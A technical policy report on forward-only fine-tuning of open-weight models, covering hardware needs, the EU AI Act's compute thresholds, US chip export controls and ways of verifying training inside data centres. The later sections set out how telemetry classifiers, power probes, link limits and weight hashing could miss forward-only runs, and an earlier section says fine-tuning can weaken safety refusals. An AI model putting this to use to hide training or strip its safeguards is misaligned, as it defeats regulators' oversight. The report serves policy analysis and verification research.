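Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can in principle change its weights, but doing so takes enough memory to hold the model, enough computation to tune it, examples or a reward to learn from, and the skill to set up the run. Forward-only methods reduce only some of these requirements.

Forward-only methods use less memory and don't need software that can run a backward pass, but they need far more computation. In the earlier budget for a model with 8 billion parameters, a two-point run took 9.5 GPU-hours and LoRA with checkpointing took 13 minutes. Forward-only methods also don't reduce the need for data. Shang and colleagues used 1,000 training examples per task and another 500 for validation.

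Forward-only tuning probably takes more skill than QLoRA at present. QLoRA has mature tools, while a forward-only user often has to adapt research code and choose a perturbation size as well as a learning rate. Forward-only methods and reinforcement learning can both learn from any score, but the user has to supply a reliable test for a good answer, which a short program can provide for a number puzzle but not for a legal letter.

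### Hardware by model size

The table gives estimated memory in GB for open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models of the same size need similar amounts. The estimates assume 4-bit weights and one text of 2,048 tokens. For QLoRA, they also assume checkpointing and adapters with 0.1% as many parameters as the model.

| Model | Parameters | Run | Tune forward-only | Tune with QLoRA | Smallest hardware |
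|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 | Recent phone or laptop |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 billion | 17 | 19 | 20 | One 24 GB graphics card |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71 billion | 37 | 38 | 42 | One 40 GB GPU (48 GB for QLoRA) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 60 | 62 | 63 | One 80 GB GPU |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 122 | 123 | 126 | Two 80 GB GPUs |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 346 | 349 | 356 | Five 80 GB GPUs |
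| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 516 | 517 | 527 | Seven 80 GB GPUs |

The last four are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. This reduces computation, but all the weights still have to be in memory. The two largest models would usually run on a server with eight GPUs.

QLoRA needs about 14% more memory than forward-only tuning for the smallest model and about 2% more for the largest. Llama-3.1-70B is the only model for which QLoRA needs larger hardware, because forward-only tuning fits on a 40 GB GPU and QLoRA does not. With texts of 1,024 tokens, QLoRA would fit on that GPU too. Forward-only tuning can also need slightly more memory than QLoRA, as with Kimi K2, which needs another 16 GB if QZO keeps its quantization scales in 32 bits.

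Forward-only tuning has a clearer memory advantage on long texts. Tuning Qwen3-32B on 32,768 tokens takes an estimated 22 GB with forward-only tuning and 44 GB with QLoRA, assuming both use FlashAttention. But almost all the difference comes from QLoRA's activation checkpoints, which a program can move to ordinary memory. Copying these 21 GB out and back takes about two seconds at 25 GB per second, while the computation for that training step would take most of a minute.

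### Whether access to run a model is access to change it

Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu argue that forward-only tuning would let many more people modify models. Most users of a quantized model can't modify it, they say, because tuning normally happens before quantization and requires training-grade clusters that these users don't have. They say their method, QES, can tune all the weights on hardware that could previously only run the model. They also expect it to allow training of models 10 to 100 times as large on the same hardware, by combining a fourfold memory saving from 4-bit weights with the twelvefold saving that Malladi and colleagues reported for MeZO.

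This argument depends on comparing against full tuning, because QLoRA already achieves most of both savings. In tests by Shang and colleagues on OPT-6.7B, QLoRA needed only 0.8 GB more memory than QZO, and ordinary LoRA on 16-bit weights peaked at 14.0 GB, slightly less than MeZO's 14.8 GB. Xu and colleagues object that QLoRA's backward pass takes significant memory because it has to convert the weights back to higher precision, but software can convert one layer at a time and then free the space.

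Shang and colleagues used QZO to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large in 12.4 GB of memory on a consumer graphics card. They calculated that regular training would need 86.4 GB, but this baseline is also a problem because 48.6 GB of it is gradients and optimizer states, which adapters would nearly eliminate. They don't report a QLoRA run on this model. They found a noticeable gap between QZO's images and the target style.

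The case that forward-only fine-tuning changes who can modify a model is stronger for machines that can't run a backward pass at all. These include phone accelerators with a closed compiler, chips limited to integer arithmetic, and servers that run only an inference engine. A company with such a server could use its own reward function to tune a model without installing training software. Permission to run one's own LoRA adapters on a hosting service could also be enough to tune them, because a customer could submit perturbed adapters, score the answers and compute the update on a laptop.

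Forward-only tuning changes little in practice for most individuals. Someone with a graphics card that can run a 4-bit model can usually already tune it with QLoRA, and get a better result in less time. Forward-only tuning mainly increases the number of machines that can modify a model, and many owners of those additional machines also have access to an ordinary GPU.

### Safety training and open release

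Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. This safety training changes the weights, so later fine-tuning can weaken it, sometimes by accident and even when the new training data are harmless. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall the copies or monitor their use.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it considered how others might modify the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Even this version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and that result contributed to the decision to release the weights.

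In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested a different safeguard, removing texts about dangerous biology from models' original training data. The resulting models resisted up to 300 million tokens of later training on such texts, but could still use the information when it was in the prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recognizes the benefits of open weights for research and business, but warns that users can remove safeguards more easily and that developers can't withdraw a released model.

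The forward-only experiments covered so far measure task skill rather than safety. Neither Shang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested whether tuning changed what the model refuses to do. Qiu and colleagues came closest, using an evolution strategy to make a model's answers shorter, which is a change in style rather than skill. The method moves the weights towards whatever the score rewards, whether or not it is harmful. Forward-only tuning can very likely weaken safety training, but these experiments don't demonstrate it.

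Forward-only tuning also gives developers little reason to repeat their release tests. When the loss is differentiable, backpropagation usually changes a model more effectively with the same data, so a model that withstands extensive tuning with backpropagation should generally withstand a two-point run. This is less certain when the model is tuned on rewards, where evolution strategies sometimes do better than reinforcement learning.

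### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the organization that develops the model and puts it on the market. The act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a test based on computation.

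Under its guidelines, the European Commission treats a modifier as the new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know that amount and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

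The relative threshold can be converted into a number of fine-tuning tokens. Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes about 6PD FLOP, and the threshold is a third of that, or about 2PD. Full tuning with backpropagation uses about 6 FLOP per parameter per token and reaches the threshold after D/3 tokens. A two-point run uses 4 and reaches it after D/2, while an evolution strategy that generates answers uses 2 and reaches it after D. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, these limits are 5, 7.5 and 15 trillion tokens. The 9.5-hour two-point run processes 128 million tokens, about 1/59,000 of its limit.

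Even the lowest fallback threshold, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, is about 8,000 times the compute that run uses. The largest EGGROLL run on a language model took 384 GPU-hours. If every GPU had run at the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 throughout, the total would be 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 4% of that threshold.

Forward-only fine-tuning usually needs far more computation than backpropagation for the same improvement, so a forward-only run would reach any given FLOP threshold after a smaller change to the model than a backpropagation run would.

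The counting rules also leave few ways to undercount the compute in a forward-only run. Operations count the same at any precision, so using 4-bit arithmetic doesn't lower the total. Recomputing activations to save memory doesn't count, which lowers the total for checkpointed backpropagation but not for forward-only tuning. The Commission excludes purely diagnostic evaluations. Scoring a perturbed model resembles an evaluation, but it should count because the score determines the update, so the computation contributes directly to changing the weights.

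One of the Commission's formulas would overstate the compute used in a forward-only run. It multiplies the number of forward passes by the operations in a full pass, which it defines as one forward pass and one backward pass. For a two-point run, applying the formula literally gives three times the true total. A modifier can use another method, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold and that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases. Those who do become providers have duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able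 to impose fines since 2 August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the EU's AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and turn to its formal powers if the discussions fail.

### What a computation threshold misses

*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, criticizes the computation threshold because a small amount of computation can still change a model's behaviour considerably. It adds that modifiers may find their computation hard to measure. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and describes it as primarily forward-looking. The criticism applies at least as much to QLoRA, which can make a similar change with far less computation.

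Below the threshold, it is unclear who is responsible for the modified model. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reads the guidelines as implicitly leaving responsibility with the original provider, even though that provider had no part in the change and, for an open-weight model, may not know that the modified version exists. Hacker argues in *Computer Law & Security Review* that a modifier's duties should depend on the extent of the change and on how severe and likely the harm is.

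A modifier can also take on legal duties without reaching the threshold. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), someone whose change turns an AI system into a high-risk one may become the provider of that system. This depends on the system's purpose rather than on how much compute the change used. A small adapter could therefore create legal duties if it helped turn a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants.

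California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, instead uses a fixed threshold and covers developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The total includes both integer and floating-point operations, so all-integer training counts, as does any fine-tuning by the same developer. Someone who tunes a downloaded model falls far short of the threshold. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, about 7 million times the computation in the 9.5-hour run.

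## Whether export controls can separate training chips from inference chips

The United States has restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. People who argue about these controls often divide chips into training chips and inference chips, though the regulations themselves hardly use this division. Forward-only fine-tuning trains a model with the operations of inference, so it could undermine any control that relies on the division.

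### How the regulations measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the controls. Its list of restricted goods has an entry for AI chips, numbered 3A090, whose text appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

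TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 does 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. In 8 bits it does twice as many operations per second at half the bit length, so its TPP is the same.

The other measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern transistors. It prevents a buyer from replacing one large chip with several small ones. An eighth of an H100 would have a TPP of about 1,980, but its performance density would still be about 19. The entry combines the two measures as follows:

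| Class | A chip belongs to it if |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP is at least 4,800, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | TPP is 2,400 to 4,800 and density 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density 3.2 to 5.92 |

None of these criteria refers to training or inference. The only criterion related to a chip's purpose is whether the maker designed or marketed it for data centres. If it did neither, the entry doesn't apply to the chip below a TPP of 4,800.

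BIS did cite training when it widened the limits in 2023, arguing that some chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as Export Compliance Daily quotes it. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) likewise describes the 3A090.b class as less powerful chips that could still train large AI systems. But TPP can't distinguish training from inference, because forward and backward passes consist mostly of the same multiply-accumulate operations.

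### Links between chips and links to memory

The original 2022 rule came closer to singling out training chips. A chip needed a licence only if it reached a processing limit of 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 GB per second with other chips. Fast links matter most when many chips train one large model together. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but had links of only 400 GB per second.

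BIS dropped the interconnect limit in 2023 and introduced one on performance density. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains the change as a response to buyers who could combine many smaller chips to match a restricted one. Buyers could also have gotten around the old limit by exchanging only seeds and scores between chips, or by averaging LoRA adapters every few hundred steps.

The 2023 criteria also did not include memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, although bandwidth often determines how fast the chip generates text. In December 2024, BIS added a class for high-bandwidth memory, 3A090.c, but it covers memory sold separately rather than already packaged with a processor.

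### The H20

Nvidia developed the H20 for the Chinese market under the 2023 limits. It performs 148 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so its TPP is 2,368, just below the threshold of 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9, just below the threshold of 3.2. The H20 therefore belongs to neither class.

The table compares it with other data-centre chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the TPP of every chip except the H20, and the memory speeds are the manufacturers' ratings. The last column shows how many 16-bit FLOP a chip can do for each byte it reads.

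| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 295 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 37 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 206 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | 218 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 281 |

An H100 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as an H20, which makes the H20 a poor choice for pretraining. But the H20 reads memory faster. An H100 has to generate more than 300 answers at once to keep its arithmetic units busy, while an H20 needs only 37, according to the earlier formula for a layer of width 8,192.

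People call the H20 an inference chip, but it can also run backpropagation. It supports 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, runs Nvidia's standard training software and has 96 GB of memory. A program that fine-tunes a model on an H100 can also run on an H20, but it will take longer.

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The stated concern was use in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The government had thus restricted the H20 for its bandwidth, although the published criteria still did not include bandwidth.

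The government reversed course in July 2025, when it told Nvidia that it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. The chip had not changed since April, so the reversal reflected a change in policy rather than a new technical judgement.

### H200 sales and remote access in 2026

In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much faster H200 in return for a 25% fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, implements the decision. BIS previously presumed it would deny a licence for such chips, but it now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits, and the B200 meets neither.

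The chip must also already be on sale in the United States, and the total processing power exported to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received in the same product. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The seller must report the interconnect bandwidth, but there is no limit on it.

Memory bandwidth therefore affects which restricted chips qualify for easier treatment, but not whether a chip is restricted. A chip with a TPP of 1,500 and a memory bandwidth of 10,000 GB per second would be excellent at generating text, yet it would fall below every limit in 3A090. BIS could restrict it only through an individual notice, as it did with the H20.

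The January rule lists training and inference together as services that a Chinese data centre must not provide to unauthorized users. Cloud operators need permission from BIS to pass on model weights "trained on the AI commodities" to undisclosed users. That wording doesn't require backpropagation, so weights tuned with an evolution strategy should also count.

Few of the permitted chips reached China at first. In May, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* cited a Reuters report that ten companies had permission to buy the H200 but none had received any. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them. Beijing had restricted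 imports, and about 600,000 H200s, with the same combined TPP as 4 million H20s, were waiting in Hong Kong.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, so BIS introduced a rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same limit applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calculates that 758 H100s or H200s are enough to exceed the limit.

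The remote-access rule covers both training and serving. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it applies to customers that train models for a restricted company or provide models to one. It exempts recommender systems, such as those that suggest products, but not systems that generate new content.

The rule may still change, as public comments are due by 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule's legal basis is also open to dispute, because BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

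### What inference chips lack for backpropagation

Manufacturers use the word "inference" for chips with very different designs:

| Chip | What the maker sells it for | Main obstacle to backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | Inference and training | None |
| Amazon Inferentia2 | Inference | Fewer links than Amazon's training chip |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Reading prompts, recommendations | Slower memory than its sister chip |
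| Nvidia Rubin CPX | Reading very long prompts | Slower memory than Nvidia's main chips |
| Groq LPU | Generating text quickly | Very little memory, inference-only software |

Google introduced Ironwood in 2025 as an inference chip, but also offers it for large training runs. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 36,900, slightly more than that of Nvidia's B200. Amazon's Inferentia2 has the same processor cores, rated speed and memory as the company's first Trainium chip.

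Huawei divides its Ascend 950 series by task. The 950PR is for processing prompts, and the 950DT, which has about two and a half times the memory bandwidth, is for generating text and for training. Processing a prompt takes much more arithmetic per byte of weights than generating text, because the prompt's tokens can all go through the model at once. Huawei uses the same chip for generation and training, so high memory bandwidth is weak evidence of a chip's purpose. Nvidia's Rubin CPX, announced in September 2025, is also for processing prompts. It combines very fast 4-bit arithmetic with cheaper memory, the opposite of the H20's design.

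The LPU from Groq, whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025, differs most from a training chip. The original version holds all its data in 230 MB of on-chip memory. A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights therefore needs at least 31 chips, and the checkpoints and working memory for a LoRA run on 2,048 tokens would need about seven more. The greater obstacle to training is the software, which Groq wrote for forward passes. The bandwidth limit in the January rule counts only DRAM, so it doesn't apply to on-chip memory. However, the LPU's TPP of about 6,000 still places it in 3A090.a.

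Most of these obstacles slow backpropagation or require new software. On phones, for example, researchers added the missing backward product to a chip sold for inference. A government that wanted to permit only inference chips therefore couldn't rely on the makers' descriptions to define them.

### The argument over inference chips

The case for targeting training is that pretraining a leading model takes so much computation that only a few organizations can do it. Limiting exports of fast chips could therefore prevent a country from producing such models, while weaker chips could still serve ordinary businesses and earn money for American companies. BIS reasoned along these lines in 2023, when it set limits that still allowed exports of the H20.

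Critics of H20 sales answer that inference has become part of how models improve. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the H20 was less efficient for training but more efficient for generating text, and that the government should ban its sale to China. That July, a group of former officials and policy experts, including the former deputy national security adviser Matthew Pottinger, made a similar argument in a letter to the Commerce Department, pointing out that the latest reasoning models owed much of their progress to inference. Reward training also uses inference to generate the answers it trains on. A country with more inference capacity can also serve more users and run more AI agents.

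Others doubt that chip controls work well for either purpose. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang called them a failure in May 2025, saying they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials seem to have concluded that selling the H200 could slow that development. A commenter in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argued that China's military relies mainly on older, domestically made chips. The commenter expected it to produce better ones if it needed them, though more slowly and at significant cost. The bureau replied that advanced chips were critical for China's most advanced weapons and supercomputers.

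The commenter's concession matters because the controls can realistically achieve only higher costs and delay. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong support Huang's side to some extent, since Beijing preferred domestic chips even when it could have American ones. They also make it harder to measure the effect of American policy, because a shortage of chips in China now has two causes. But the growth of rented computing in Southeast Asia suggests that Chinese companies still wanted the restricted chips.

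### A reward-training run on H20s

An example shows how much the H20's low arithmetic speed matters for training on rewards. Suppose a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights generates 100,000 answers of 4,000 tokens each, 100 at a time. Like Llama-3.1-8B, it shares keys and values among attention heads, so its key-value cache takes 0.13 MB per token. Suppose also that both chips reach half their rated speeds.

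To add one token to each of the 100 answers, the chip reads 16 GB of weights and, on average, 26 GB of cache. The reading takes 25 milliseconds on an H100 and 21 on an H20. The arithmetic takes about 3 milliseconds on an H100 and 22 on an H20. A chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the total time is set by whichever takes longer. The H20 spends nearly equal time on each and finishes slightly sooner, in about 22 milliseconds compared with 25 on the H100.

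Learning from the answers with checkpointed LoRA takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 1.9 × 10¹⁹ in total, and arithmetic limits its speed. The whole run then takes the following number of GPU-hours:

| Step | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the answers | 28 | 24 |
| Learning from them with backpropagation | 11 | 72 |
| Reinforcement learning, total | 39 | 96 |
| Evolution strategy with as many answers | 28 | 24 |

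Rank-1 perturbations would add about 1% to the memory traffic, and rebuilding the updates would take less than a minute over the whole run.

Reinforcement learning takes two and a half times as many GPU-hours on H20s as on H100s, compared with nearly seven times for work limited by arithmetic speed. An evolution strategy closes this gap if it needs no more answers than reinforcement learning. It can use up to 1.4 times as many answers on an H100, and up to four times as many on an H20, before it becomes slower than reinforcement learning on the same chip.

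So forward-only training has its clearest advantage on the type of chip the 2023 limits allowed. Whether anyone can exploit this depends on how many answers the training needs. In the ESSA experiments, the evolution strategy needed about 15 times as many answers as reinforcement learning on one instruction-following test. At that ratio, the H20 run would take 360 GPU-hours instead of 96.

A simpler option for a company with a few faster chips is to generate the answers on H20s and do the backpropagation on H100s. This takes 24 + 11 = 35 GPU-hours and requires about one H100 for every two H20s. Larger batches would also favour the H100, and with 200 answers at a time, the two chips would generate text at about the same speed.

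The advantage disappears when the loss is differentiable, because checkpointed LoRA then needs far less computation than a two-point run on either chip.

### What forward-only tuning changes for the controls

Limits on arithmetic performance remain effective against pretraining. No published result shows that a forward-only method can pretrain a competitive frontier model, and the small integer model trained from scratch needed 180 times the GPU-hours of backpropagation. Switching to a forward-only algorithm therefore doesn't make a stock of inference chips practical for pretraining.

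Forward-only methods make it somewhat harder for export controls to separate chips that can do post-training from chips that can only run inference. H20-class chips could already run reinforcement learning, so the case for restricting them on that ground never depended on forward-only methods. Those methods matter more for chips that can't run a backward pass, but the organizations the controls target are also the most capable of writing the software those chips lack.

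Forward-only tuning would most undermine a policy of allowing unlimited sales of inference-only chips, though the United States has not adopted such a policy. Even if a manufacturer blocked backpropagation in hardware or firmware, the chip's owner could still tune LoRA adapters with an evolution strategy, as long as the chip accepted adapters and returned answers. Permanently fixing the base model's weights in the chip wouldn't prevent this either. Regulators would therefore have to limit the number of chips or monitor their workloads instead of relying on the chips' inability to train.

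Limits on quantity apply however a buyer trains, but their effect depends on the unit of measurement. A total of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s or 5,068 H20s, and in the worked example those H20s would generate almost eight times as many answers per hour as the H100s. The remote-access rule is looser still, because it covers only chips in 3A090 and related entries, and the H20 falls below their thresholds. A foreign data centre could apparently rent any number of H20s to a Chinese company unless BIS intervened with an individual notice. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that the rule gives BIS this power. If the aim is to limit reward training and large-scale inference as well as pretraining, BIS would need to count memory bandwidth alongside TPP, both when it classifies a chip and when it adds up a data centre's capacity.

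## Telling training from inference inside a data centre

Several proposals for governing AI would restrict large training runs, or require reports on them, but leave ordinary use of models alone. Someone outside the data centre then has to find out whether its chips are training models or serving them. An executive order of October 2023, rescinded in January 2025, required American developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and gave cloud providers a role in reporting those of foreign customers. An international agreement could also cap training and allow serving, or limit how many chips a data centre may link together. Forward-only tuning changes a model with the same operations used to serve it, so it removes some of the differences these rules rely on.

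### What inspectors would look at

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory and record its hash, a short fingerprint. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that the transcript would have produced the saved weights. The proposal covers large training runs and explicitly leaves out small-scale fine-tuning.

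*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers distinguish training from inference. Providers normally can't see a customer's code or data, but they already know how many chips the customer rents and for how long, and they often record power use and network traffic. They could use this information to estimate how much computation a workload used (compute accounting) and whether it was training or inference (workload classification).

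*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six independent layers of checks for agreements between rival states. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters, combined with re-running part of the declared work. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, and would work equally well for any training method.

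The table shows how the main signals apply to forward-only tuning.

| Signal | Training with backpropagation | Forward-only tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation | Counts in full | Counts in full |
| Traffic between copies of the model | Usually gradients | Scores, sometimes new weights |
| Memory | Weights, gradients, optimizer states, activations | Close to inference |
| Power use over time | Forward pass, backward pass, update | Forward passes, update |
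| Weights | Change | Change |
| Inputs | Training examples | The same tasks, scored repeatedly |
| Declared code | Contains a backward pass and an update | Contains perturbations and an update |

Memory use was already a weak signal of training. In the earlier estimates for Llama-2-7B, checkpointed LoRA needed only 0.6 GB more than forward-only tuning, and an inference engine's cache can take up far more than that. Only someone who can read the inputs can see that the same tasks are being scored repeatedly, and ordinary evaluations also repeat tasks many times.

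A check that looks only for backpropagation would miss forward-only tuning. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate the feasibility of software that blocks backpropagation as low. They think it would take 2 to 15 years to develop and may be impossible. They also consider network equipment that lets data flow through a model's layers in only one direction. Even if both worked perfectly, a forward-only run could still proceed, because it needs neither backpropagation nor a backward flow of data.

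### Tests on real GPUs

Researchers have tested workload classification on real hardware, though only on a small scale. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia GPUs provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with up to eight GPUs working together. The classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy.

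Rahman and Tajdari argue that training has to use more energy than inference because a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, and that the two can't use equal energy on the same number of tokens unless training stops updating the weights. This doesn't hold for forward-only methods, which update the weights but use about as much energy per token as inference. These methods need more energy in total only because they process more tokens. Rahman and Tajdari name no forward-only method among their training workloads, so the accuracy they report for their classifier doesn't show how well it would recognize one.

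Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it wasn't trained on. The data centre's operator can't falsify an outside probe's readings in software.

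The clearest sign of training in these recordings was the optimizer update, which depends mainly on memory speed and draws power in a different pattern from the passes before it. Forward-only tuning also has to update the weights, and MeZO might even be easier to recognize because it rewrites all of them four times per update. But Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings each contained at least one complete update, whereas an evolution strategy can generate answers for many minutes between updates, so a five-second recording would often miss them.

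Both pairs of researchers also tested their classifiers on training they had disguised, and the classifiers missed some of it. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look for timing and memory measurements that would still indicate real activity if nobody could trust the chip's own counters.

A classifier with 98% accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms when training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training, it would flag about 99 of them along with roughly 300 other jobs. A regulator could raise the threshold for an alarm but would then miss more training. Heim and colleagues give a similar warning about older studies with 95% accuracy, and add that real data centres have more varied software and hardware than the experiments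 did.

Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, and Rahman and Tajdari have published the code for their workloads. It would take fairly little work to add MeZO and an evolution strategy to both collections and test whether the classifiers recognize forward-only tuning.

### Limits on linking chips

A limit on linking chips relies on training and inference needing different traffic. Scher and Thiergart work through an example with Llama 3.1 405B, in which H100s sit in groups of 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links between groups.

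When many groups train one model by backpropagation, each must send and receive a full set of gradients for every batch. With 405 billion gradients of 2 bytes each and a batch every 6.2 seconds, that takes 131 GB per second in each direction. A group that only serves the model needs to receive about 85 KB of text tokens per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

Newer training methods narrow this gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that developers could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them by another factor of 100, which reduces the traffic to 13.1 MB per second. They therefore suggest a limit of 125 KB per second (1 megabit). That is enough for text, but this training run would take about 100 times as long. Loading the model at that speed would take 75 days, so they would allow a fast transfer perhaps once every 48 hours.

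They acknowledge that the limit could fail if training needed less traffic between groups than inference does. Forward-only tuning can need less. The scores from a population of 2,048 would pass through the slow link in less than a tenth of a second. The published EGGROLL system for vLLM would be much slower under the limit because it sends full weights between copies of the model, but the method doesn't require sending them.

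The limit loses little of its intended effect, however, because it targets pretraining across thousands of chips, for which forward-only methods currently need far too much computation. Limits of this size never separated fine-tuning from inference. A group of 128 H100s has about 10 TB of memory, enough to fine-tune any model in the earlier hardware table using ordinary LoRA with no traffic outside the group.

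Scher and Thiergart consider the limit highly feasible within two years. They calculated their figures rather than measuring them in a data centre trial, and describe them as illustrative. Shavit mentions restricted links as a possible reason to exempt some chips from monitoring. Such an exemption would make sense for a rule on pretraining, but not for one that also covers fine-tuning.

### Checking that the weights stay the same

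Comparing the weights on a server with an approved version would detect tuning by any method that changes them. Shavit suggests using snapshots of the weights to check inference as well as training. Changing even one weight changes the hash of the whole set, so a forward-only run would fail the check both while it tested perturbed weights and after it updated them.

The check has to cover everything that affects the model's output, including LoRA adapters and quantization scales. QZO, for example, can tune only the scales and leave every integer code unchanged. Checking is simplest for a service that offers one fixed model. A provider that lets customers load their own adapters would need to approve each adapter, or accept that the weights will keep changing.

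Nobody has yet shown that a chip's firmware can monitor changes to a model's weights on a large cluster. The firmware would have to find the weights in memory, and different programs store them in different places. Scher and Thiergart rate this monitoring as moderately feasible within three years, but say it is unclear how to implement it or how reliable it would be.

Occasional snapshots would also miss most small runs. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and inspectors would examine about 3,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP among 100,000 chips. The largest EGGROLL run on a language model used 32 GPUs for 12 hours, which would produce only one or two snapshots. Inspectors who examined 3% of the chips would have about a 5% chance of finding a snapshot from that run. A backpropagation run of the same size would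 be just as hard to find, so a rule on fine-tuning would require much more frequent checks.

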